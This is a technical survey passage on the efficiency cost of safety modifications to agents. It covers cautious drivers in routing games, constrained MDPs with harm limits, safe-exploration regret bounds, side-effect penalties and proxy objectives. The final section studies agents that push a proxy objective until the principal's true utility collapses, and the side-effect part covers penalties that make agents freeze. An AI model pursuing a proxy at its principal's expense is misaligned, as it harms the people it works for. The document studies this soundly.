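An example with two roads illustrates this. The narrow road takes 1.5x hours when a fraction x of the drivers uses it, and its delay is certain. The wide road takes 1 hour on average regardless of traffic, but its delay has a variance of 0.25. Ordinary drivers fill the narrow road until it also takes an hour, at x = 2/3, so the average trip takes 1 hour. Cautious drivers count the wide road as 1.5 hours, so they all take the narrow one, and the average trip takes 1.5 hours. The ratio of the two averages is 1.5, which equals 1 + γκ.

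A planner could achieve a lower average travel time than either group by sending only a third of the drivers down the narrow road. Those drivers would take half an hour and the rest an hour, for an average of 50 minutes. The cautious equilibrium takes 1.8 times as long as this optimum. Ordinary drivers take 1.2 times as long as the optimum, so caution accounts only for the remaining factor of 1.5. Nikolova and Stier-Moses compare the two equilibria to separate the effect of caution from the effect of selfishness. This matters most when delays are steep. In *The Impact of Worst-Case Deviations in Non-Atomic Network Routing Games*, Kleer and Schäfer (2016) point out that on some networks of parallel roads the ratio to the optimum is unbounded, while the ratio between the two equilibria is a constant.

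The ratio between equilibria can also be less than 1. Suppose that in Pigou's original example the narrow road's delay is uncertain, with a variance of 0.25 times its mean. Cautious drivers count its delay of x hours as 1.5x, so only two-thirds of them use it, and the average trip takes 4/9 + 1/3 = 7/9 of an hour, or about 47 minutes, instead of an hour. The average falls because caution happens to move drivers off the road they were overusing. A lone agent cannot gain in this way, because it already picks the best option by its original objective before the modification.

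### A network in which caution costs more

On some networks the loss exceeds 1 + γκ. The simplest has the same shape as the network Dietrich Braess used in 1968 to show that an extra road can make every trip longer. Two routes lead from the start to the destination, one through a junction called North and the other through one called South, and a one-way link runs from North to South. The following delays come from *Asymptotically tight bounds for inefficiency in risk-averse selfish routing* (Lianeas, Nikolova and Stier-Moses, 2015), with γκ set to 0.5.

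| Road | Mean delay in hours | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Start to North | 0 for up to half of the drivers, then rising to 0.5 for all of them | 0 |
| South to destination | The same | 0 |
| Start to South | 1 | 0.25 |
| North to destination | 1 | 0.25 |
| North to South | 1 | 0 |

Half of the ordinary drivers go through North and half through South, and every trip takes 1 hour. Taking the link would not save time, since that trip would also take an hour.

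Cautious drivers count each uncertain road as 1.5 hours. They all drive from the start to North, across to South and on to the destination, which takes 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 2 hours. A driver who instead took the uncertain road from North would have a mean delay of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 hours but would count it as 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, so no driver has a reason to switch. The ratio is 2, or 1 + 2γκ.

The drivers' collective caution leaves every driver worse off, even after allowing for their dislike of uncertainty. By the cautious standard, each trip counts as 2 hours at the cautious equilibrium, but would count as only 1.5 hours if the drivers split up as ordinary drivers do.

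### Why the loss has a limit

Nikolova and Stier-Moses proved that the price of risk aversion is at most 1 + γκη, where η is a whole number that depends on the network. Their proof compares the traffic on each road at the two equilibria. It uses what they call an alternating path, which runs from the start to the destination but may follow some roads backwards. The path follows a road forwards only if ordinary drivers use it at least as much as cautious drivers do, and backwards only if cautious drivers use it more.

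Such a path always exists. For any set of junctions that includes the start but not the destination, the traffic leaving the set minus the traffic entering it must be the same at both equilibria, because the same number of drivers have to leave the set. If cautious drivers used every outgoing road more than ordinary drivers, and no incoming road more, their net outflow would be larger, which is impossible. So the path can leave the set by at least one road, either forwards along an outgoing road or backwards along an incoming one. We then add the junction at the other end of that road to the set and repeat the argument until we reach the destination.

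On the Braess network above, the path runs forwards from the start to South, backwards along the link to North, and forwards to the destination. Write F for the total mean delay on its forward roads and B for the total on its backward roads, at the cautious equilibrium. The next step is to show that

average cautious trip ≤ (1 + γκ)F − B.

The cautious drivers reach South through North, so by their own count that route is no longer than the direct uncertain road. By the same count, going from North to the destination through South is no longer than taking the uncertain road from North. Adding these two comparisons counts the link twice, so subtracting it once shows that the whole trip counts as no longer than the two uncertain roads minus the link. Caution inflates the uncertain roads by a factor of at most 1 + γκ, and the link counts for at least its mean delay, which gives the inequality.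 In this example the bound is 1.5 × 2 − 1 = 2 hours, exactly the length of the cautious trip.

Now write F′ and B′ for the same totals at the ordinary equilibrium. Forward roads carry at least as much traffic there, so F ≤ F′, and backward roads carry less, so B ≥ B′. A similar comparison of routes for ordinary drivers shows that their average trip is at least F′ − B′. Therefore

average cautious trip ≤ (1 + γκ)F′ − B′

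= (F′ − B′) + γκF′

≤ average ordinary trip + γκF′.

Finally, let η be the number of separate forward stretches in the path. Each stretch is part of a route that ordinary drivers use, so it takes no longer than an ordinary trip. F′ is therefore at most η times the duration of an ordinary trip, which gives the bound of 1 + γκη. The single-agent proofs needed only one comparison by the agent's own standard, but this proof needs one for each place where the path changes direction.

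The series-parallel networks are the ones that always have an alternating path that only goes forwards, so for them η = 1 and the bound is 1 + γκ. These are the networks that can be built from a single road by repeatedly splitting a road into two consecutive ones or replacing it with two side by side. The two-road example reaches this bound. The Braess network has η = 2 at worst, and the example above reaches 1 + 2γκ.

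### Larger networks

An alternating path visits each junction at most once, so in a network with n junctions, including the start and the destination, η is at most (n − 1)/2, rounded up. With γκ = 0.5, the resulting bound is 3.5 for 10 junctions and 26 for 100. This bound grows with the network but holds however steeply delays rise with traffic. Bounds on the price of anarchy depend on that steepness instead of on the size of the network.

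Some large networks reach the upper bound. In their 2015 paper, Lianeas and colleagues replaced each of the two uncertain roads in the Braess network with a smaller copy of the whole network, adjusted the delays to fit, and repeated the process. Each round doubles the number of junctions, n, and the amount by which the ratio exceeds 1. With γκ = 0.5, the ratio is 2 for 4 junctions, 3 for 8, 5 for 16 and 9 for 32. The ratio equals the upper bound whenever n is a power of two. Kleer and Schäfer used a different family of networks to reach the bound for every n from 4 upwards.

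Kleer and Schäfer also allowed drivers to misjudge delays for any reason, not only caution. If drivers see each delay as between its true value and 1 + β times that value, the same bound holds with β in place of γκ. The bound also extends to drivers who underestimate delays. For example, if every estimate is within 1% of the truth and the network has 10 junctions, the average trip is at most about 10% longer than it would be with perfect estimates. Kleer and Schäfer proved that finding the worst misjudgement for a particular network is NP-hard, even with linear delays. No fast method is therefore likely to exist, which is another reason a general bound is useful.

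All of this assumes that every driver has the same start and destination. With several destinations but one start, the bound still grows only in proportion to the size of the network and the total traffic. With two groups that have different starts and destinations, it can grow exponentially. Kleer and Schäfer give a series of such networks whose size grows only polynomially with a parameter p. The ratio is at least 1 + βF(p + 1), where F(n) is the nth Fibonacci number, so it is more than 3,000 for p = 19 and β = 0.5.

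### Bounds for players who follow altered costs

A city has far more than 100 junctions, so a bound that grows with the size of the network is too loose to be useful there. Limiting how steeply delays can rise gives a bound that does not grow with the network. The general method comes from *Playing the Wrong Game* (Meir and Parkes, 2014), which studies drivers who act on altered costs while an observer scores the outcome by the true costs. Costs can be altered by caution, a toll, a mistake or concern for other people.

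Suppose the true cost of a road with traffic x is c(x), and drivers act as if it were ĉ(x). Meir and Parkes adapt the smoothness inequality to include both. They require that, for any two levels of traffic x and x′,

c(x) · x + ĉ(x) · (x′ − x) ≤ λ · c(x′) · x′ + μ · c(x) · x,

with μ below 1. If ĉ = c, the left side is just c(x) · x′, and this is the usual smoothness condition for roads.

Let x now be the traffic at an equilibrium of the altered game and x′ the traffic in a planner's optimum. Imagine freezing every altered cost at its equilibrium value. All the drivers are already on routes that are cheapest at these costs, so rearranging them into the planner's pattern cannot lower the total. In other words, the sum of ĉ(x) · (x′ − x) over all roads is at least zero. Adding it to the true social cost C(x) therefore gives

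C(x) ≤ C(x) + Σ ĉ(x) · (x′ − x) ≤ λ · C(x′) + μ · C(x),

and so C(x) is at most λ/(1 − μ) times the optimum. Meir and Parkes credit this theorem to Bonifaci, Salek and Schäfer, who had used it for tolls.

For cautious drivers, Meir and Parkes show that the condition holds with λ = 1 + γκ and with the same μ as for ordinary drivers. The bound is

(1 + γκ)/(1 − μ),

which is the price of anarchy for that class of delays multiplied by 1 + γκ. For linear delays (of the form ax + b) it is 4/3 · (1 + γκ), or 2 when γκ = 0.5. Since ordinary drivers cannot beat the planner's optimum, the bound also applies to the price of risk aversion. Lianeas and colleagues later found a shorter proof.

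Kleer and Schäfer improved the bound for linear delays to (1 + γκ)²/(3/4 + γκ), which is 1.8 when γκ = 0.5. The two-road example reaches this bound, so it is exact for the ratio to the optimum. The worst ratio between the equilibria of cautious and ordinary drivers may be lower. Nikolova and Stier-Moses give a Braess network with linear delays on which cautious drivers need 2.5 hours and ordinary drivers 1.5, so the worst ratio between the two equilibria for γκ = 0.5 is between 1.67 and 1.8.

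For steeper delays, Lianeas and colleagues built networks with a ratio of 1 + γκ/(1 − μ), where μ can be 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. With μ = 3/4 and γκ = 0.5, the ratio is 3, well below the upper bound of 6. With the same μ and γκ = 10, the ratio is 41 and the upper bound is 44, so the bound is nearly exact for very cautious drivers.

The table gives the bounds for γκ = 0.5. The first five rows compare cautious drivers with ordinary ones. The other rows compare cautious drivers with the optimum, so their bounds also apply to the comparison with ordinary drivers.

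| Situation | Bound | Value at γκ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One driver, fixed delays | 1 + γκ | 1.5 |
| Series-parallel network, any delays | 1 + γκ | 1.5 |
| Braess network, any delays | 1 + 2γκ | 2 |
| 8 junctions, any delays | 1 + 4γκ | 3 |
| 100 junctions, any delays | 1 + 50γκ | 26 |
| Any network, linear delays | 4/3 · (1 + γκ) | 2 |
| Any network, linear delays, improved | (1 + γκ)²/(3/4 + γκ) | 1.8 |
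| Any network, quadratic delays | 1.626 · (1 + γκ) | 2.44 |
| Any network, quartic delays | 2.151 · (1 + γκ) | 3.23 |

A planner who knows both the layout and the delays can use whichever bound is smaller. With linear delays, that bound is 1.5 for parallel roads and 1.8 for a city.

Meir and Parkes also show why the condition has to link the true and altered costs. Suppose one road always takes 1 hour and another takes 2x/α hours when a fraction x of drivers use it, but drivers plan as if every road carried α times its actual traffic. They see the second road's delay as 2x, so half of them use each road. With α = 100, the average trip takes 0.505 hours, although everyone could take the second road and arrive in 0.02 hours. The ratio is about 25, and it grows without limit as α rises. Both the true and the altered delays are linear, so each satisfies the ordinary smoothness condition, but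 the loss is large because the altered delay on the second road is 100 times the true one. Milder pessimism can help. With linear delays, drivers who plan for exactly twice the actual traffic reach the planner's optimum on every network.

Drivers may also differ in how cautious they are. Kleer and Schäfer found that on series-parallel networks, the average level of caution determines the bound. If half of the drivers have γκ = 0.5 and the rest are ordinary, the ratio is at most 1.25. On other networks, there is no such bound when a minority's costs can be altered arbitrarily. In a Braess network from Meir and Parkes, two of the roads each take (2x)^M hours when a fraction x of the drivers use them. Ordinary drivers split evenly between the two roads and need 1 hour. If 1% of the drivers switch to a route that uses both roads, each road carries 50.5% of the traffic instead of 50%. With M =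 500, everyone else's trip then takes about 145 hours.

### When the loss is unbounded

Without a cap on variance, the price of risk aversion is unbounded even with two roads, because the ratio in the two-road example is 1 + γκ, which grows without limit as κ does. Nikolova and Stier-Moses consider a cap reasonable because the variability of a delay in real traffic is never many times its mean. Someone who programs cars to be cautious can instead cap the penalty itself. If the program never adds a penalty of more than half a road's mean delay, Kleer and Schäfer's results apply with β = 0.5, however large the variance is.

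Even with a cap, the loss is unbounded if networks can be arbitrarily large and delays arbitrarily steep. When all drivers share a start and a destination, limiting either the size of the network or the steepness of the delays is enough to bound the loss.

### Other models of caution

Variance is convenient for proofs, but standard deviation is a more natural measure for commuters who leave a safety margin, because they think in minutes. However, standard deviations don't add up along a route. Two independent roads with standard deviations of 30 minutes each have a combined standard deviation of about 42 minutes, so the second road adds only about 12. The best way to continue from a junction then depends on how the driver got there, and the proof step that compares partial routes no longer works in general.

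Nikolova and Stier-Moses still obtained 1 + γκ for series-parallel networks and 1 + 2γκ for the Braess network, where κ now limits the standard deviation relative to the mean. In 2018, Lianeas and colleagues listed finding an upper bound for all networks as an open problem. For linear delays, a smoothness argument by Kleer and Schäfer covers every network. It gives a bound of 2.4 when γκ = 0.5, but no bound when γκ is 3 or more.

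In *Risk sensitivity of price of anarchy under uncertainty*, Piliouras, Nikolova and Shamma (2016) studied congestion games with uncertain costs under a wide range of attitudes to risk. Each player in these games adds a whole unit of traffic. According to Lianeas and colleagues, the paper shows that the price of anarchy can fall under some models of risk aversion and become unbounded under others. A designer who makes agents more cautious therefore can't rely on a bound without specifying how the agents weigh risk.

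Later work found a similar result for auctions. In *Price of Anarchy for Mechanisms with Risk-Averse Agents*, Kesselheim and Kodric (2018) found that many smoothness bounds for auctions still hold when bidders are risk-averse. The bounds fail for all-pay auctions, in which losers also pay their bids.

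## An agent with a limit on expected harm

A designer can limit how much harm an agent may cause on average without changing its objective. Unlike a ban, this limit still lets the agent use a harmful option some of the time. How often it can do so gives a bound on the utility the agent loses.

### Mixing a useful policy with a safe one

A Markov decision process is a model of an agent that acts in steps. At each step the agent observes the current state and picks an action, which determines its reward and the probabilities of the next state. Let V(π) be the total reward the agent can expect under policy π. A constrained Markov decision process adds a second total, the expected harm C(π), and a limit d. The agent must

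maximise V(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d.

In the late 1990s, Altman showed in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* how to solve such problems with linear programs. Linear programs work here because if an agent randomly picks one of two policies at the start and follows it, its expected reward and expected harm are both weighted averages of the two policies' figures.

The same fact gives a bound on the loss. Let π* be the best policy without the limit, with reward V* and harm C*, and suppose that C* is above d, since otherwise the limit changes nothing. Let π₀ be a safe policy with reward V₀ and a harm c₀ below d. If the agent follows π* with probability p and π₀ otherwise, its expected harm is

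p · C* + (1 − p) · c₀,

which equals d when p = (d − c₀)/(C* − c₀). As long as V₀ is not negative, the mixture's reward is at least p · V*. The best policy within the limit does at least as well as the mixture, so

cost ratio ≤ 1/p = (C* − c₀)/(d − c₀).

When π₀ is the safest policy available, d − c₀ is the slack, which is the furthest the agent can stay below the limit. The bound depends only on amounts of harm, so we don't need to know the safe policy's utility beyond the fact that it isn't negative.

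Suppose the delivery company's van can take a fast route, which delivers 100 parcels a day with 5 near-misses on average, or a slow route, which delivers 40 parcels with 1 near-miss. The company limits near-misses to an average of 2 a day. The van can then take the fast route on a fraction p = (2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 1/4 of days, and it delivers 25 + 30 = 55 parcels a day on average. Without the limit it would deliver 100, so the ratio is 100/55, or about 1.82. The general bound is 4 because it covers the case where the slow route delivers nothing, which gives a ratio of exactly 4.

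If the company knows what the slow route is worth, it can also bound the additive loss, which is at most (1 − p) · (V* − V₀). Here that is 3/4 of 60, or 45 parcels. This bound holds even when rewards are negative.

The limit holds only on average. On a quarter of days the van still has 5 near-misses, as it did before the company set the limit.

### The price of harm

If the company raised its limit from 2 near-misses to 3, the van could take the fast route on half of all days and deliver 70 parcels instead of 55. Each permitted near-miss is therefore worth 15 parcels. This number is the limit's Lagrange multiplier, also called its shadow price, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines as the rate at which the best achievable value improves when the limit is relaxed.

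The price also appears when the company replaces the limit with a charge. Suppose it deducts λ parcels from a policy's score for each near-miss above the limit and adds λ for each one below it. The score of a policy π is then

V(π) + λ · (d − C(π)).

| Price λ | Score of the fast route | Score of the slow route | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 50 | 70 |
| 15 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| 20 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

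The charge never brings the score of a policy within the limit below its reward, so the highest score at any price is at least the best reward within the limit. In this example, the lowest value in the last column is 55, which equals the reward of the best mixture. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the two values are always equal if rewards are bounded and some policy keeps expected harm strictly below the limit. For problems with finitely many states and actions, *Finite-Time Complexity of Online Primal-Dual Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2021) credits the result to a 1999 theorem by Altman.

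This agreement is why the price bounds the additive loss. Write λ* for the price with the lowest value in the last column, and V_d for the best reward within the limit. At that price no policy scores above V_d. In particular the original optimum does not, so

V* + λ* · (d − C*) ≤ V_d, and therefore V* − V_d ≤ λ* · (C* − d).

The loss is at most λ* times the amount by which the original policy exceeds the limit. This is the earlier bound for a penalty, with λ* as the weight. In the example, the bound is 15 × 3 = 45 parcels, which is exactly the loss. The bound can also be larger than the loss. If there were a middle route with 90 parcels and 3 near-misses, the van would alternate between the middle and slow routes and deliver 65 parcels. The loss would then be 35 parcels, but λ* would be 25 and the bound would be 75 parcels.

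The safe policy cannot score above V_d either, which limits the price itself:

λ* ≤ (V_d − V₀)/(d − c₀).

*A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) includes a lemma showing that λ* is at most 1 divided by the slack. Substituting this limit into the bound on the loss, and using V₀ ≥ 0, gives the ratio (C* − c₀)/(d − c₀) again, so the two approaches lead to the same guarantee.

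The right penalty does not by itself enforce the limit. At a penalty of 15 the two routes score the same, so an agent that maximises the score may take the fast route every day. At 14 it will always take the fast route and at 16 always the slow one, so no penalty makes it prefer the mixture. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) notes the general problem that the set of policies that maximise the score at the best penalty differs from the set that solve the original problem.

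### Three ways to lose the bound

The ratio bound goes to infinity as the slack goes to zero, and so can the true loss. Suppose the slow route closes, so the van must either take the fast route or stay in the depot, with no parcels and no near-misses. The slack then equals the limit d, and the cost ratio is 5/d. The ratio is 2.5 for a limit of 2, 50 for 0.1 and 500 for 0.01. The true loss doesn't grow this way if the safe policy is itself useful. With the slow route open and a limit of exactly 1 near-miss, the slack is zero, but the van still delivers 40 parcels.

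The bound also fails if the agent is not allowed to randomise. Suppose the slow route delivers one parcel instead of 40, again with 1 near-miss. With a limit of 2, a van that chooses between the routes at random can deliver 25.75 parcels on average, and the ratio is within the bound of 4. A van that must take the same route every day has to take the slow one, and the ratio is 100.

Usually the agent needs very little randomness. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that with K limits on long-run average costs, some optimal policy randomises in at most K states. A fixed schedule can sometimes replace randomness altogether. If the van takes the fast route every fourth day, it has 5 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8 near-misses in four days, an average of 2 a day. Randomness may also be unnecessary when choices are continuous, since a driver who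 can pick any speed may not need to alternate between fast and slow. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* gives conditions under which policies without randomness have no duality gap in problems with continuous states and actions.

Finally, some harms are so bad that a designer requires them to have probability zero. Choosing routes at random doesn't help here, because a van that takes a risky route once in a thousand days still takes the risk. If every useful route carries even a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident, the van must stay in the depot. The cost ratio then has no finite value, even though a limit of one in a million might have cost the company nothing.

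### Staying safe while learning what is safe

So far the agent has known how much harm each policy causes. An agent that doesn't know this has to learn it by trying policies, and any trial may break the limit. Researchers measure the resulting loss of utility as regret, which here means the agent's total shortfall over T rounds compared with the best policy within the limit. If regret grows in proportion to √T, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

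An agent that knows nothing can't guarantee that its first action is safe. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) observes that guarantees of zero violation generally assume that the violation in any one step is bounded and that the agent starts with a policy that stays below the limit by a known margin.

*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff et al., 2016) considers a company that wants to test new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any time. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly picks from a list of options with unknown average rewards. Here, one option is the current website, whose average reward μ₀ the company knows. The total reward up to any round must be at least 1 − α times what the current website would have earned, and the 10% limit means α = 0.1.

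Their algorithm keeps a budget. Each round with the current website adds αμ₀ to the budget, and the agent tries another option only if it can be confident that the budget will stay above zero. With μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, each safe round adds 0.05, and a trial of a worthless option uses up 0.45. The agent must therefore be ready to spend nine safe rounds on one bad trial. Leaving out logarithmic factors, regret over T rounds with K alternatives grows as

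√(KT) + K/(αμ₀).

Without the revenue limit, the regret would grow as √(KT), so the limit adds only a term that does not grow with T, except through logarithms. Wu and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. The obvious alternative, building up the whole budget before exploring, multiplies the regret by about 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 in the example. If an adversary rather than chance sets the rewards, their method adds a term to the regret that grows as 1/(αμ₀)², and they left open whether this is avoidable.

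Unlike a company that can cover a loss with saved revenue, a power grid can't make up for an overloaded line with earlier hours of safe operation. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) therefore requires every action to be safe. The agent picks a point from a continuous set, and the loss and the harm are both linear functions with unknown coefficients. It first picks at random from a small region that is certain to be safe, then restricts itself to actions that would be safe under every set of coefficients consistent with its observations. This restriction may exclude the best safe action, which adds a loss that Amani and colleagues call the regret of safety.

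How fast that loss fades depends on how far the expected harm of the best safe action is below the limit. If this gap is positive and the agent knows it, regret over T rounds grows as √T, the same rate as without a safety limit. If the gap is zero or unknown, the paper's bound on regret grows as T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000.

The slower rate covers the cases that matter most, where the limit rules out the original optimum. When the loss is linear and the set of actions is convex, a best safe action strictly below the limit is also the best action overall, so the limit does not reduce the agent's utility once the agent has learned enough. If the limit rules out the original optimum, the best safe action is therefore exactly at the limit and the gap is zero.

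*Optimistic Safety for Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Constraints* (Hutchinson, Chen and Alizadeh, 2024) achieves a regret of √T without such a gap, in a related problem where the agent also receives noisy measurements of the harm. Earlier methods for that problem had a regret of T^(2/3) because they began with a long phase of pure exploration. The new algorithm first picks an action that would be good if the limit were as loose as the evidence allows. It then scales this action back towards a known safe one until even a pessimistic estimate of the harm is within the limit. This applies the mixing argument in every round, using estimated harms instead of known ones.

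Their proof splits the regret into the loss from scaling back, which they call the cost of safety, and the regret the agent would have had without scaling back. The cost of safety is at most a constant times √T/s, up to logarithmic factors, where s is the slack of the known safe action, meaning how far its expected harm is below the limit. Halving the slack doubles this bound.

The best results so far concern constrained decision processes in which the agent's losses can change arbitrarily between episodes, while the expected harms are fixed but unknown. A 2025 algorithm called S-OPS kept within the limit in every episode, with a regret bound of √T/s² for a starting policy with slack s below 1. In October 2026, Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, improved the bound for that algorithm to √T/s. They then gave a new algorithm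 with regret

√T/ρ + 1/(sρ),

where ρ is the largest slack that any policy has. The agent need not know ρ.

Their algorithm first searches for a policy with a large slack. Whenever it tries a policy that might break the limit, it mixes that policy with the starting policy, using the same formula for p as above but with a pessimistic estimate in place of C*. After about 1/(sρ) episodes, it has found a policy with a slack of at least ρ/2, which it uses as its safe policy from then on. Suppose that s = 0.01, ρ = 0.1 and T is a million. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the 2025 bound is 10 million, which is more than the agent could lose if each episode's loss is between 0 and 1. The improved bound for the same algorithm is 100,000, and the bound for the new algorithm is 11,000.

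Zuo and Stradi also proved that no safe algorithm can improve on this rate, apart from logarithmic factors. Part of the proof compares a situation where a good action causes harm exactly at the limit with one where its harm is above the limit by about 1/√T, too little to detect reliably in T episodes. To be safe in both, the agent must choose something else with probability about 1/(ρ√T) in every episode, which adds up to √T/ρ over T episodes.

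The table leaves out constants, logarithms and the number of options.

| Source | What must stay within the limit | Growth of regret |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Total revenue so far | √T + 1/(αμ₀) |
| Amani and colleagues, gap Δ known and positive | Every action | √T + 1/Δ² |
| Amani and colleagues, gap zero or unknown | Every action | T^(2/3) |
| Hutchinson and colleagues | Every action | √T/s |
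| Zuo and Stradi | Expected harm in every episode | √T/ρ + 1/(sρ) |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because their settings differ. Safety adds a fixed amount to the regret when the agent can save up a budget. In the last row, it instead multiplies the main term by 1/ρ, and the lower bound shows that this factor is unavoidable in that setting.

Slack also determines how much data an agent needs. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives a method for finding a nearly optimal policy that does not break the limit at all. The number of samples it needs grows as the inverse square of the slack, so halving the slack quadruples the data. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) covers training in which people's judgements replace a programmed reward. Its method keeps every policy it tries within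 all the limits, with high probability. The margins stay above a fixed floor however long training lasts.

### Penalties on side effects

All these methods need somebody to define the harm. Designers often can't list everything an agent might damage, so some researchers penalise side effects in general. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed attainable utility preservation in *Conservative Agency*. It is based on the idea that breaking a machine or spilling paint makes many different goals harder to achieve, including goals nobody has written down.

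The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most that an agent could expect to earn from auxiliary reward i after taking action a in state s, and write ∅ for doing nothing. The agent's reward for each step becomes

R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where R is the original reward. The fraction measures how much the action changes the agent's ability to pursue the auxiliary goals, compared with doing nothing for one step. In one small grid world, the agent had to reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner from which it could never be moved. Five random auxiliary rewards were enough for it to learn to do so.

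Doing nothing never incurs a penalty, and this can make the agent useless. In most of these grid worlds, reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The agent can then earn nothing more from any auxiliary reward, so the fraction equals 1 and the total reward for reaching the goal is 1 − λ. Turner and colleagues used λ = 0.67 by default, which gives a total of 0.33. If λ is above 1, the total is negative and the agent never goes to the goal.

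The same happens with any penalty that is zero for an idle agent and positive for every useful policy. Let an idle agent have a reward of zero. A policy with reward V and expected penalty P scores V − λP, which is negative when λ exceeds V/P. If there are finitely many policies, some λ exceeds this ratio for every useful one, and doing nothing is then optimal. In the delivery example, a λ above 20 parcels per near-miss makes the fast route worse than staying in the depot, and a λ above 40 does the same for the slow route. The company then delivers nothing, and the cost ratio has no finite value.

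A limit on expected harm is less abrupt. With a limit of 0.1 near-misses a day, the van could still take the slow route on one day in ten and deliver 4 parcels a day on average.

The first tests of attainable utility preservation in a large environment used SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die according to simple rules. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced the game as a benchmark for methods that avoid side effects. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) rewarded agents for creating or removing certain cells and measured how much they disturbed green cells, which did not affect the reward. The table compares agents trained by the same algorithm with and without the penalty.

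| Task | Reward with the penalty | Side effects, as a share of those without it |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, static level | Higher | 28% |
| Create cells, static level with more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Create cells, level with randomly appearing cells | 111% | 39% |
| Remove cells, static level | About the same | About 75% |

A reward of 111% corresponds to a cost ratio of 0.9, which would be impossible if the unmodified agent were optimal. But both agents were still learning, and Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have helped by guiding the search. In separate runs on the first task, the penalised agent earned 98% of the reward with just over half of the side effects. These runs ended with a penalty weight of 0.1. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving.

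Recent work has run into the same difficulty as these older results from a grid game. *RLVP* (2026) studies penalties for rule violations that a program can check, and calls the problem the inaction trap. When agents trained on the penalty alone, with no reward for finishing the task, their success rate fell to zero in every run. Agents trained on the outcome alone solved the tasks but committed many violations. The training that consistently gave high success with almost no violations included the outcome reward, credit for following the rules, and demonstrations of how to do the task without breaking them.

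## An agent that picks at random from the best of a trusted set of actions

The bounds so far are based on how well the modified agent does on its original objective, so any drop counts as a loss. But designers can rarely write down everything they want, so they usually give the agent a proxy objective that approximates it. An agent that pursues the proxy hard enough may ruin things the proxy leaves out. A modification that lowers the proxy score can therefore leave the designers better off.

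### When the objective leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world by a list of numbers called attributes. The principal, whom the agent works for, wants every attribute to be as high as possible, but because of a physical constraint, past some point the agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The agent's proxy objective includes only some of the attributes, and the agent keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as it can go.

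One of their examples is a system that recommends posts to users. The principal values ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The designers put only revenue and quality in the proxy, because the other two are harder to measure. Suppose revenue and quality start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and the system raises revenue and quality at the expense of the other two.

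| | Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest proxy | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

A modified system that stops partway has a cost ratio of 14.14/10, or 1.41, when measured by the proxy. The ratio by true utility is 14.14/20, or 0.71, so the principal gains from the modification. A system that never leaves the starting point has a cost ratio of about 7 by the proxy, but it still does better for the principal than a system that maximises the proxy.

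True utility can't fall very far in this example. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that true utility can fall without limit when, for every level of utility, the possible states of the world that reach that level form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad. Under this condition, maximising any proxy that omits an attribute eventually takes true utility below any given level, as long as an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This is true whichever attributes the designers include and however the agent optimises. If the condition doesn't hold, an unlimited fall is not guaranteed.

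Suppose true utility is the sum of two attributes, A and B, but the proxy is A alone. Raising A to t lowers B to −2^t, so each further unit of A lowers B by twice as much as the last. True utility is then t − 2^t, which is −1 at t = 1, −27 at t = 5 and −1,014 at t = 10. If B cannot go below −32, the agent has to stop at t = 5, and true utility falls no lower than −27. If each unit of A instead lowered B by one unit, true utility would never change, and omitting B from the proxy would do no harm.

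Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also considered remedies. If the agent leaves every omitted attribute exactly as it was, any gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the recommendation example, however, the agent could then do nothing, because raising revenue or quality would require lowering something else. The principal can also revise the proxy at regular intervals, but this guarantees improvement only if the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly relative to how often the principal revises the proxy.

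### Proxies that are nearly right

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) also examines when maximising a proxy does harm, and objects that this model covers only proxies that omit attributes. A simpler kind of proxy might include every attribute but weigh them wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies that case, with the example of a restaurant program whose proxy includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. The program will never choose a plan if another is better on one count and no worse on the other. But many plans pass this test, including one that serves as many meals as possible and satisfies nobody. The paper proves that for any plan that passes, there is a proxy that rises with both attributes and ranks that plan first.

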